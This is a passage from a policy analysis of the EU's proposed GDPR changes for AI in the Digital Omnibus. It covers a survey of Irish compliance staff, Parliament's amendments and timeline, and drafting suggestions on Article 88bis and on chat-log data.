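*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance staff surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry. Companies can also already use data this way if they pass the balancing test, so the result may reflect dislike of current practice more than of the reform.

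Lokke Moerel co-wrote the 2016 prediction that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned, but White quotes her view that the Commission's AI provisions "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify".

### What Parliament could change

Parliament may be friendlier to developers than the governments were. Liberties' *Tech & Rights*, a civil liberties group's newsletter, observed that the Council was defending the GDPR's core protections while Parliament seemed readier to reduce them. Members have tabled over 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that, by noyb's count, 248 of those from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, would weaken privacy. But the joint draft report that Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published in June largely preserves people's rights under the GDPR, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU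 lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

If Parliament votes in February, the EU will miss its leaders' target of agreeing the package by the end of 2026. Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January, will then lead the talks for the governments, starting from Ireland's text.

For chat logs, two small drafting points matter more than the choice between an article and a recital. Negotiators could keep the restriction on prompts in the sensitive data exception. They could also move the Cypriot sentence about other provisions into Article 88bis itself and name Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) there. If the governments believe that the article does not affect purpose limitation, they would lose nothing by making the second change, and it would spare users several years of litigation over that question.
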